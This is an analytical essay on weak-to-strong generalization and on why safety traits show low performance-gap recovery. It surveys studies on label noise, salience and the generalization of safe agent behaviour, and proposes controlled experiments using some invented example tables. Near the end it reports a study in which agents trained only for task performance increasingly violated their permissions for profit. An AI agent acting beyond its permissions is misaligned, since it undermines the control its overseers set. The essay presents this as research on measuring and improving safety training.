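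Menon and colleagues measured the effect of label noise by flipping training labels and testing small neural networks on correct ones. They flipped 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones, and averaged the results over 100 random choices of which labels to flip. Balanced error rose from 6.9% to 10.5% on a set of spam emails, but only from 3.6% to 4.1% on images of handwritten digits. They note that the damage was greater on smaller datasets, which is a concern for safety traits because they often have few labels.

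How this affects PGR depends on which model loses the most. The scores in the table are invented.

| Effect of the wrong training labels | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because there is plenty of data | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor gets worse, student holds up | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Supervisor gets worse, student gets worse with it | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
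| Ceiling gets worse | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Noisy labels might lower the supervisor's score the most if the small model needs many labels to learn a task that the large one can already partly do, or the ceiling's score the most if the large model trains long enough to memorise the wrong labels.

The student may even be trained on better labels than the ceiling. If 27% of the recorded labels are wrong at random, the "ground truth" used to train the ceiling is only 73% accurate. A supervisor that averages out enough of these errors to reach a true accuracy of 80% would give the student more accurate labels, and the student could then match or beat the ceiling without any sophisticated method.

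Published results suggest that a worse supervisor doesn't always lower PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained the same 14-billion-parameter student on labels from two supervisors, GPT-2 and the better Qwen-1.8B. The ceiling was the same in both cases. The results for plain training, without a confidence loss, were:

| Task | Accuracy of GPT-2 | PGR with GPT-2 | Accuracy of Qwen-1.8B | PGR with Qwen-1.8B |
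|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7% | 46% | 83.8% | 45% |
| CosmosQA | 67.2% | 21% | 79.1% | 21% |
| BoolQ | 64.9% | 4% | 78.9% | 18% |

On SciQ and CosmosQA, using a supervisor that was 12 to 19 points less accurate barely changed PGR, but on BoolQ, PGR fell from 18% to 4%. The two supervisors are different models and probably make different kinds of mistakes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of errors. It does show that the supervisor's accuracy alone is not enough to predict recovery.

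### Supervisors with simulated errors

Burns and colleagues tested the kind of error separately from the number of errors. They trained linear probes on the activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ questions. The weak supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce anything the supervisor did, including its mistakes. The supervisor trained on 10,000 items and labelled 13,000 others.

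For comparison, they made weak labels by flipping correct labels at random until the error rate matched the supervisor's. They also mixed the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the predictions of a probe with 300 features.

| Weak labels | Could the student learn the errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a probe with fewer features | Yes | Little improvement on the supervisor |
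| Correct labels with random flips | No | Student far more accurate than its labels |
| Predictions of a 300-feature probe with random flips added | Only the probe's own errors | Student about as accurate as the 300-feature probe |

In the mixed case, the student learned the probe's own mistakes but not the random flips, so it matched the supervisor's accuracy from before the noise was added. With label accuracy held constant, PGR was near zero for learnable errors and high for random ones.

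The team repeated the test with full language models on several of the benchmarks. They started with correct labels and flipped as many as a real weak supervisor gets wrong, choosing which to flip in different ways: at random, the longest or the shortest prompts, the items the strong ceiling was least confident about, and those it got right with the most confidence. They compared these label sets with a real supervisor's labels. The students' performance varied widely even though every set of labels was equally accurate.

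With a real supervisor's labels, a student often improved at first and then began to copy the supervisor's errors. When the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, students began copying them much sooner, because prompt length is easy to detect. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included an added sentence that revealed the weak label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match its training labels perfectly by reading that sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 ± 0.003. With the auxiliary confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108.

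The added sentence changed how easily the student could imitate the supervisor, but not what the student knew about the tasks. A PGR near zero therefore doesn't prove that a model represents a concept poorly. A defender of the salience hypothesis could reply that the sentence made the supervisor's opinion more salient than the truth. That is a fair reading, but if it is right, we can't infer from a low PGR that the concept is faint.

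Burns and colleagues tried adding random noise to the weak labels, which by the same logic might make the supervisor's errors harder to copy. The students matched the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but their final performance didn't improve. A loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels didn't help either. Burns and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary and not fully tuned.

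The weighting rule suggests why the noise made no difference. Random flips at rate r multiply the strength of both the true pattern and the supervisor's errors in the weak labels by 1 − 2r, so the errors remain as easy for the student to learn, relative to the truth, as they were before.

Removing suspect labels had more effect, but only when the weak labels were very bad. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of items in each class that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but the benefit disappeared once they were 70% to 80% accurate.

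### How much of the supervisor's error the student copies

The weak labels in a real experiment lie somewhere between the random and the fully learnable cases. The test answers show roughly where. On a yes-or-no task, the student's gain in accuracy is

gain = share of items where it corrects the supervisor − share where it spoils a right answer

A student at 0.80 with a supervisor at 0.70 might correct 15% of the items and spoil 5%. Two students with the same gain of 0.01 can behave quite differently. One might correct 2% and spoil 1%, so it has copied its supervisor almost completely. Another might correct 15% and spoil 14%, so it often disagrees with its supervisor but is right only about half the time when it does. Errors that are easy to copy would explain the first student but not the second. Weak knowledge of the task is a much better explanation for the second.

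Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. With plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can happen only if the student makes some of the same mistakes. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, on both the reward data and the benchmarks. This was surprising because larger models have more capacity to imitate. It is also evidence that easily copied errors don't fully explain the poor recovery in reward modelling, which persisted as students grew.

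Two models can make the same mistake without one copying the other, because the item is hard or its recorded label is wrong. A researcher can separate these mistakes from copied ones by checking how often the strong ceiling, which wasn't trained on the weak labels, makes them too.

Yao and colleagues prove that a student's error can differ from its supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student that matches its supervisor perfectly therefore also inherits any errors that came from bad recorded labels.

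Li and Cai give an exact formula for one simple case, a student that fits the weak labels by linear regression on fixed features. Its gain over the supervisor, measured in squared error, is

gain = the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features can't express − the error the student would make even with correct labels

They also show that without some correct labels, a researcher can't tell which kind of error the supervisor makes, however many predictions the models make on unlabelled data. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the trained students are identical, and only the truth differs. One student is better than its supervisor by 3 units of squared error in one situation and worse by 1 in the other.

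### Random and patterned errors since 2025

Recent theory also helps explain why students improve and then get worse. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a strong model that learns from a weak one when some training items contain an easy clue, some a hard clue and some both. The weak model can use only the easy clue, but it labels the items with both clues correctly, and the strong model learns the hard clue from them. With plenty of data, the strong model becomes almost perfect early in training. If training continues, it may start to forget what it has learned as it fits the weak model's wrong labels on some of the items that contain only the hard clue.

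Safety data could work the same way. Openly rude harmful requests contain the easy clue, while politely worded ones contain only the hard clue. If few requests are both rude and plainly dangerous, the student has little chance to learn to recognise danger without rudeness. This is an extrapolation, since the theory covers an idealised model.

Xu and colleagues compared patterned and random label errors on medical images. They trained image classifiers on labels from a much larger vision-language model, together with some expert labels. They then replaced the model's errors with random errors at the same rate.

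| Images | AUROC with the model's own errors, compared with random errors |
|---|---|
| Tissue samples | Lower by 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Skin lesions | Lower by 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 labels | Higher by 0.03 to 0.04 |

On tissue samples and skin lesions, the patterned errors did more harm, as the results with simulated supervisors would suggest. With them, adding more machine-made labels eventually stopped improving the classifier's accuracy. On the tissue samples, six classifiers with 8 million to 89 million parameters all levelled off at AUROCs between 0.841 and 0.865, so the labels rather than classifier size limited performance.

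These classifiers were smaller than the model that supervised them, which is the reverse of weak-to-strong training. A strong student may have learned enough in pretraining to avoid copying errors that a small classifier would copy. The comparison between kinds of error is still useful because it held the error rate constant on real data.

The chest X-ray exception suggests that patterned errors don't always lower recovery. The vision-language model judged only whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, and the researchers applied that judgement to every condition. The resulting labels were often wrong about a particular disease, but they still carried some information about every disease, which random flips would have destroyed. A supervisor that marks every rude reply as harmful might help a student in the same way if rude replies are often harmful, even if it mislabels as many items as a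 careless annotator.

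## Experiments that separate the explanations from salience

The checks so far can show that label noise, class imbalance or a small gap could have lowered a PGR. To find out which one did, an experiment has to change one factor and hold the rest constant. It needs to compare a safety task with a capability task, which is an ordinary task such as science questions with a reliable answer key. If the capability task's PGR is as low as the safety task's once it is given the same label errors, class mix or gap, there is little left for salience to explain.

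As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run these controls on safety and capability tasks together, but some have used parts of the design. Wen and colleagues used the same models and score for chat preferences, maths and code. Burns and colleagues gave students label sets of equal accuracy with different kinds of error, and Xu and colleagues did something similar with medical images.

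### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "deficit" means capability PGR minus safety PGR. The column on label errors describes the capability task, and the columns on agreed items and class balance describe the safety task.

| Cause of the low safety PGR | Add the safety set's label errors to a capability task | Test only on items annotators agree on | Balance the classes | Match gaps and ceilings | Raise salience, same labels |
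|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Falls with random flips | Little change | Little change | Deficit stays | Little change |
| Systematic label errors | Falls only with patterned flips | Rises | Little change | Deficit stays | Little change |
| Class imbalance | Stays high | Little change | Rises | Deficit stays | Little change |
| Small gap | Less stable, no steady fall | No steady change | No steady change | Deficit disappears | No steady change |
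| Badly trained strong model | Stays high | Little change | Little change | Deficit shrinks | Student and ceiling both improve |
| Low salience | Stays high | Little change | Little change | Deficit stays | Safety PGR rises more than capability PGR |
| Safe behaviour that generalises poorly to new tasks | Stays high | Little change | Little change | Deficit stays | Little change |

An imprecise experiment will find little change whatever the cause, so it can't test a prediction of little change. If several causes act at once, more than one of these experiments would narrow the deficit without closing it.

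### Adding the safety set's errors to a capability task

The researcher needs the flip rate of the safety labels, estimated from fresh annotations, and a capability task with a dependable key. If the safety labels have an error rate r and the capability labels already have an error rate r₀, the share of capability labels to flip is

f = (r − r₀) / (1 − 2r₀)

With 20% errors in the safety labels and 3% in the capability key, f is 0.17 / 0.94, or 18%.

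1. Flip labels across the whole capability dataset before splitting it, because the safety set has errors in its training and test labels alike. Keep a copy of the original key.

2. Make one version with random flips and another with patterned flips. The pattern should copy what relabelling revealed about the safety set. If annotators erred mostly on long conversations, flip the longest items. A more realistic but more expensive version has the safety annotators answer the capability questions without the key.

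3. Retrain the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on each version, and repeat with several draws of the random flips.

4. Score every model against both the flipped labels and the original key.

The main advantage of a capability task is that it allows scoring against both the flipped labels and the original key, whereas a contested safety set has no clean key. If PGR falls only against the flipped labels, the errors distorted the measurement, and the student may have learned the task well. If it falls against both, the errors also damaged what the student learned relative to the ceiling.

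An easy mistake is to add noise to the weak labels instead of the recorded labels. The supervisor and the ceiling then train on clean data, unlike in a noisy safety set. Another mistake is to test only random flips and conclude from a stable PGR that label errors don't matter.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) studied models that train on their own answers. On problems with 19- and 20-digit numbers, these answers, whose errors reflect the model's own biases, gave worse results than randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. The models still did well with up to 80% of the training data corrupted at random. That figure doesn't carry over to yes-or-no tasks, where flipping 80% of the labels would teach the model the opposite of the truth. When a problem has many possible answers, random wrong ones rarely coincide, so the right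 one can still stand out.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped increasing shares of the preference labels used to train four reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, adding to any errors already in the data. The models' scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a test for reward models, did not change significantly until 40% of the labels were flipped. Random errors at the 27% rate estimated for the BeaverTails harmlessness preferences therefore seem unlikely to greatly lower a ceiling. The experiment had no weak supervisor, so it doesn't show how such errors affect a student.

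Patterned errors can also do less harm when some labels are known to be right. On skin lesions, Xu and colleagues found that the labelling model's own errors lowered AUROC by about 0.19 compared with random errors when training included at most 100 expert labels, but by only 0.075 with 1,000. All versions of the experiment should therefore use the same number of training items and the same number of verified labels.

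### Testing only on items that annotators agree on

If wrong or contested test labels hide the student's ability, PGR should rise on the items that annotators agree on. To test this, a researcher can collect several new labels for each test item, keep the items whose labels are unanimous, and rescore the three models on them without new training.

Filtering by agreement also selects easy items, which can change PGR even when every label is correct. In the earlier example, where half the test set was clear and half was hard, the true PGR was 0.5 overall but 0.25 on the clear half, because the supervisor was already good at clear items. Filtering could therefore lower a good student's PGR and lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that disagreement had been harmless.

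A control filter helps separate the two effects. The researcher removes the same share of items from the capability test set, taking the hardest ones, and measures how much PGR moves when only difficulty changes. This requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the annotators. Burns and colleagues tried two, one of which grades items by the smallest model that gets them right. That measure works poorly on a contested set, because items with wrong labels look hard.

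For the other difficulty measure, GPT-4 repeatedly judged which of two questions was easier, and the team turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The scores agreed fairly well with human difficulty ratings for maths, but less well for some language tasks. Longer questions tended to get higher difficulty scores even though small models sometimes found them easier. Long conversations in a safety set could be overrated in the same way, so a researcher should compare the scores with a sample of human ratings before using them.

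The labels used to filter items should come from different people than the labels used for scoring, since using the same labels for both inflates agreement. The filter may also remove more harmful items than harmless ones, so the score should be balanced accuracy or AUROC.

If the budget allows, a better experiment keeps the disputed items and relabels them under clearer instructions, so that only the labels change and the test set stays equally difficult.

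### Balancing the classes

Only retraining shows whether imbalance affected learning. The simplest way to balance a harm dataset is to drop harmless items from both training halves, but this also shrinks the dataset. To control for size, a third version drops the same number of items at random, keeping the original class mix. Any difference between the two smaller versions is then due to balance rather than size.

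The reverse experiment discards less data. The researcher drops positive items from a balanced capability task until 7% of the remaining items are positive, as in ToxicChat, and retrains all three models. If the capability PGR in AUROC falls to the safety figure, imbalance is enough to produce a PGR that low. Both versions of the capability task should again have the same number of items.

### Matching gaps and ceilings

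Suppose the supervisor scores 0.68 on a safety task and the ceiling model scores 0.80. A capability task with scores of 0.70 and 0.95 is a poor comparison, because its gap is about twice as wide and its ceiling is close to perfect. One with scores of 0.67 and 0.81 is much better.

To find capability tasks that match the safety task, a researcher can train only the supervisor and ceiling on many capability tasks and keep those where both scores are within 0.03 of the safety task's. Before matching, the safety and capability ceilings need the same tuning and learning-curve checks. Otherwise a badly trained safety ceiling would be matched with a capability task that is truly hard.

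As with a minimum gap, the researcher should calculate the final PGR on fresh items. They should also use the same supervisor for every task.

When few capability tasks closely match the safety task, the researcher can use all the capability tasks instead. Plotting PGR against the gap and the ceiling for, say, 20 tasks gives an expected PGR for each combination of gap and ceiling. The deficit to explain is how far the safety task's PGR falls below the expected value. This works only if the safety task's gap and ceiling fall within the range the capability tasks cover.

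### Raising salience without changing the labels

One experiment is to make the strong model more familiar with the subject while keeping the weak labels the same. One way to do this is generative fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce text on the subject without telling it which examples are good.

1. Collect unlabelled text about the trait, written by models no stronger than the supervisor.

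2. Train the strong model to generate that text, then make the student and the ceiling from copies of the result.

3. Repeat with the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, to measure what extra training does by itself.

4. Repeat both versions on the capability task. If salience is unusually low for the safety trait, the safety PGR should gain more.

5. Report the ceiling's score minus the student's as well as PGR.

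The last step is there because PGR can rise when the student has come no closer to its ceiling. The scores below are invented.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Ceiling minus student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Student and ceiling both gain 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Only the student gains 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

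If general skill raises the student and the ceiling by two points each, PGR rises from 0.10 to 0.25, although the weak labels still leave the student nine points below the ceiling. Giving the ceiling the same treatment is a necessary control, but it doesn't prevent this, because a PGR below 1 always rises when the student and the ceiling gain equally and the supervisor's score stays the same.

A method that needs fewer resources adds a few solved examples to every prompt during fine-tuning. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. With a budget equivalent to about 650 weak labels, two weakly labelled examples in each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, averaged over three common-sense tasks. At larger budgets the gain was between zero and two percentage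 points. The results depended heavily on the accuracy of the labels used for fine-tuning but very little on the accuracy of those in the prompt.

Mallen and Belrose think the prompts work by making the task more salient. The examples did not have to be correct to help, which fits this explanation, since they could be indicating what the task is rather than teaching it. But the experiment covered only capability tasks, with three seeds and standard deviations of about two points, and Mallen and Belrose did not measure salience separately. Extending the experiment to a safety task would need only a new dataset.

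### A hypothetical study

Suppose a researcher expects safety tasks to recover 0.30 less than capability tasks. How many tasks and seeds would show it?

PGR varies a great deal between tasks of the same kind, as the published range from −11% on BoolQ to 61% on SciQ suggests. Assume that its standard deviation between tasks is 0.20, that the gap is 0.20, that each model's score varies by 0.01 between runs, and that each test set has 2,000 items. With k seeds, the variance of one task's measured PGR around the family's average is then about 0.040 from differences between tasks, 0.004 / k from training runs, and 0.003 from the choice of test items. The number of tasks needed in each family, for an 80% chance of detecting a real deficit at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

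n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.040 + 0.004 / k + 0.003) / deficit²

For a deficit of 0.30 and three seeds, this gives 7.7 tasks per family, which a small-sample correction raises to nine. Using one seed would raise the requirement to ten, while using ten seeds would leave it at nine, because more seeds don't reduce the variation between tasks. If the deficit were 0.15, which is closer to the difference between reward modelling and the benchmarks with the smallest supervisor, each family would need about 32 tasks.

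Finding nine safety tasks is hard. Splitting one dataset into nine parts doesn't help, because the parts share annotators and instructions and so count as little more than one task.

Experiments that change each task need fewer tasks, since they compare a task with itself. If the effect of a change has a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks, nine tasks and three seeds give a standard error of about 0.04 for a family's average change. The table shows invented results for such a study, with capability tasks chosen to match the safety tasks in gap and ceiling.

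| Version | Safety PGR | Capability PGR | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, scored by AUROC | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Only agreed test items, with matched difficulty | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Balanced training data | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Random errors added to the capability tasks | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Patterned errors added to the capability tasks | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Extra training on text about the same subject | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
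| Extra training on unrelated text | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Each deficit has a standard error of about 0.10. Patterned errors lowered capability PGR by 0.21, five times the standard error of the change, while random errors at the same rate lowered it by 0.03. Safety PGR also rose on agreed items. Text on the same subject raised safety PGR by 0.07 and capability PGR by 0.06, so salience helped the safety tasks about as much as the capability tasks. These results would suggest that systematic label error is the main cause.

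They would not rule out salience. The remaining deficit of 0.09 has a 95% range from about −0.11 to 0.29, so the real difference could still be substantial. A larger study could narrow that range.

The researcher should name the main comparison in advance, because with six changed versions the chance that at least one passes the 5% test by luck is about 26% if the tests are independent. The study takes about 700 fine-tuning runs, counting each supervisor, student and ceiling, plus the passes over unlabelled text. This is feasible with small open models but expensive with large ones.

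### Fine-tuning on preference text

Burns and colleagues came closest to such a salience experiment on preferences when they did extra fine-tuning on unlabelled ChatGPT replies. They built on the observation that a model trained to generate online reviews learns to represent sentiment clearly without sentiment labels. The extra fine-tuning raised PGR on reward modelling by 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same fine-tuning.

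Most of the rival explanations would not predict this improvement, because the step corrected no labels and changed neither the class mix of the comparisons nor how much annotators disagreed. The same students could recover more from the same supervision, which fits the claim that part of the original shortfall came from how the models represented the subject.

Several other causes could have produced the gain:

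- The extra training may have improved the student and the ceiling equally. The supervisor did not get it, so PGR would rise without the student getting closer to the ceiling, as in the invented example. The paper describes the gain in PGR, and the comparison that matters here is the change in the two models' accuracies.
- People or stronger models wrote some of the replies. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak information, much as pretraining text does. If raters tend to prefer replies by stronger models, a student that has learned how such replies read has a clue about preference.
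- The base models had little practice with chat conversations, so the training may have taught them the format. No version used conversations on other subjects to test this.
- The same step might help on any task. The team suggested trying it on the other tasks but did not report doing so, and the benchmarks might have gained as much as reward modelling.

To deal with the leak, Burns and colleagues propose collecting replies only from weaker models. Adding unrelated text and a benchmark would turn their test into the matched experiment described above.

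When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, they also trained a chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next. This helped a lot on chess, a little on the benchmarks, and not at all on reward modelling. The gap between supervisor and student is therefore a poor explanation for the reward-modelling result.

### How pretraining could determine recovery

Recent theory gives reasons to expect real differences between traits. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) represent the true concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and training as a search for that direction. They show that a model starting from a random direction, which is almost at right angles to the true one, learns essentially nothing in the time allowed, even from correct labels. Pretraining helps if it starts the model close enough to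 the true direction.

Inside that region, weak labels pull the student towards the truth. If D is the student's distance from the true direction, μ measures how steeply the error falls towards it, and φ limits the bias in the supervisor's labels, the pull is at least

μD² − φD

This is positive when D > φ / μ. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, the guaranteed pull disappears at a distance of 0.2, and at smaller distances the supervisor's bias can hold the student back. Recovery therefore depends on pretraining to start, and the supervisor's errors can limit how far it goes.

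The theory predicts that a model with too little pretraining fails even with correct labels, so this kind of low salience would lower the ceiling as well as the student's performance. If the ceiling is high but the student performs poorly, the supervisor's errors are the likelier cause.

The paper also tested real models, using checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of two open models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. It used preference data on harmlessness and helpfulness, with supervisors of about one billion parameters. Students trained from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Students from later checkpoints did better, and their performance eventually levelled off with some fluctuation. On the harmlessness data, the accuracy of linear probes on Pythia's activations explained about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy (R² ≈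 0.90). Across the experiments, probe accuracy predicted student accuracy better than the model's general pretraining loss did.

This is the most direct evidence that salience matters for a safety trait, but the 90% is less impressive than it looks. The students were linear classifiers on a frozen model, so the experiment compared two linear classifiers that read the same activations, and better activations should help both. The scores are also accuracies, so a later version could beat an earlier one without recovering a larger share of its gap. The study has no capability task, which its limitations section leaves to future work, so it shows that harmlessness recovery improves with pretraining, but not that harmlessness lags behind anything else.

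In Awano and Suzuki's theory, weak labels pick out a direction inside a subspace learned in pretraining. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes s^1.5 training examples, where s is the dimension of the subspace. A trait that pretraining has narrowed down to 400 dimensions would need eight times as many examples as one in 100 dimensions, because 4^1.5 is 8. If recovery is poor because the trait needs more examples, adding weak labels should raise recovery until the supervisor's own error limits it, whereas adding labels should make recovery worse if the student is copying errors. Training the student on a quarter, half and all of the weak labels would help tell the two explanations apart, although both could apply at different stages of training.

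Their result also depends on nearly all training inputs belonging to the target task, and they assume the strong model generates those inputs itself. A preference set in which only some pairs concern harm would not meet the first condition. The mixture of subjects could then cause low recovery even if the model represents harm well.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) presents another theory, which can predict recovery without ground-truth labels and is therefore useful where annotators disagree. It compares the main patterns in the two models' internal activations to find the overlap between what the supervisor's main patterns leave out and what the student's cover. The student copies supervisor errors that fall in this overlap but not those outside it, even if the student fits its training labels perfectly. A smaller overlap therefore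 means better recovery.

Across molecular predictions and five language tasks with 52 language models, the overlap correlated with student performance. The measure predicts trends rather than a specific PGR, and the theory treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to fixed activations. On a safety task, the measure could show whether the models with the lowest recovery are the ones whose activations predict low recovery. If they aren't, bad labels become the more likely cause, because they can distort PGR but not the overlap.

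### Is safe behaviour harder to generalise?

Safety tasks may also differ in a way unrelated to salience or faulty measurement. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. They study AI agents that act in an environment over many steps. The agents learn by imitating a teacher on some tasks and then attempt others.

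The theory covers a standard control problem, in which a controller steers a system at the lowest cost. The safe controller must also perform well under the worst disturbance that could happen. The comparison uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the best controller for a given small change in the task. A high constant means that similar tasks can need quite different controllers, so examples from one are less help with another. Under three technical conditions, the safe constant is at least

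α³ / (a × (2 + 4b²c))

times the unsafe one. Here a, b and c measure the size of the matrices for the system's own movement, the effect of the controls and the inverse cost of using them, and α is a number up to 1 that measures how well the three line up. With α, b and c all equal to 1, the factor is 1 / (6a). It is 16.7 for a = 0.01 and 1.7 for a = 0.1, but 0.67 for a = 0.25. A factor below 1 guarantees nothing, and Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge this. In their simulations, however, the safe constant was always larger, even when the conditions did not hold.

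They then trained agents to imitate a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The errors in the table measure how far the agent's actions were from its teacher's, so they are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Control problem, limited data | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
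| Simulated drone | Avoids marked danger zones | 0.6 | 145 |
| Simulated drone | Copes with disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Simulated drone | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records, language model | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records, language model | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The last pair is closest to weak-to-strong training. GPT-5.2 taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to handle customer records, with or without safety requirements in the teacher's prompt. The safe teacher, for example, warned users about invalid email addresses and avoided saving personal information without notice. The Llama agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks their error grew by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the other.

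None of the rival explanations applies here. No human annotators disagreed, and the teacher was far stronger than the student, so the labels weren't weak and the study has no PGR. However, the agent's listed inputs don't include the teacher's safety requirements, so it may have had to infer the rules from examples, which would be harder than following instructions. Also, an action farther from the safe teacher's action is not necessarily more dangerous.

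A cause like this would lower the scores of both the ceiling and the student on new kinds of task, so PGR could rise or fall. It would seldom show up in a standard experiment, where the test items come from the same dataset as the training items. An experiment can test for it by holding out whole kinds of task, such as every request about medicine, and comparing how much the ceiling loses on safety and on capability. If this cause is present, adding new kinds of task to the training data should help more than adding items of the same kinds.

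This explanation partly overlaps with salience. Slutzky and colleagues suggest that agents might generalise better if they learned representations that simplify the relationship between a task and its safe execution. Someone who favours salience could call this the same problem, because the model lacks a clear internal representation of what it has to learn. The two explanations still lead to different experiments, because text about danger could make danger more salient without teaching an agent what to do about it in an unfamiliar task.

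*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives evidence that safe behaviour can transfer. Its agents could profit by doing things that their permissions did not allow. Training them only to do the task well increased these violations, while safety training reduced them and preserved most of the useful work. The improvement held when the names, documents and tools changed but the underlying rules stayed the same, and on 24 new tasks in which the researchers changed the wording and scope of the permissions. When a permission became broader, the safety-trained agents used it, so they had learned more than to be cautious.

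The two results are compatible if generalisation depends on the complexity of the rule. "Stay within your permissions" has a similar form in every task, whereas the right precaution for a drone depends on where it is going. Some safety traits would then generalise well and others badly, as Pawelczyk and colleagues found with gains in robustness but none in privacy. There may be no single deficit for "safety", so a researcher with a low figure for one trait should run the controls on that trait.
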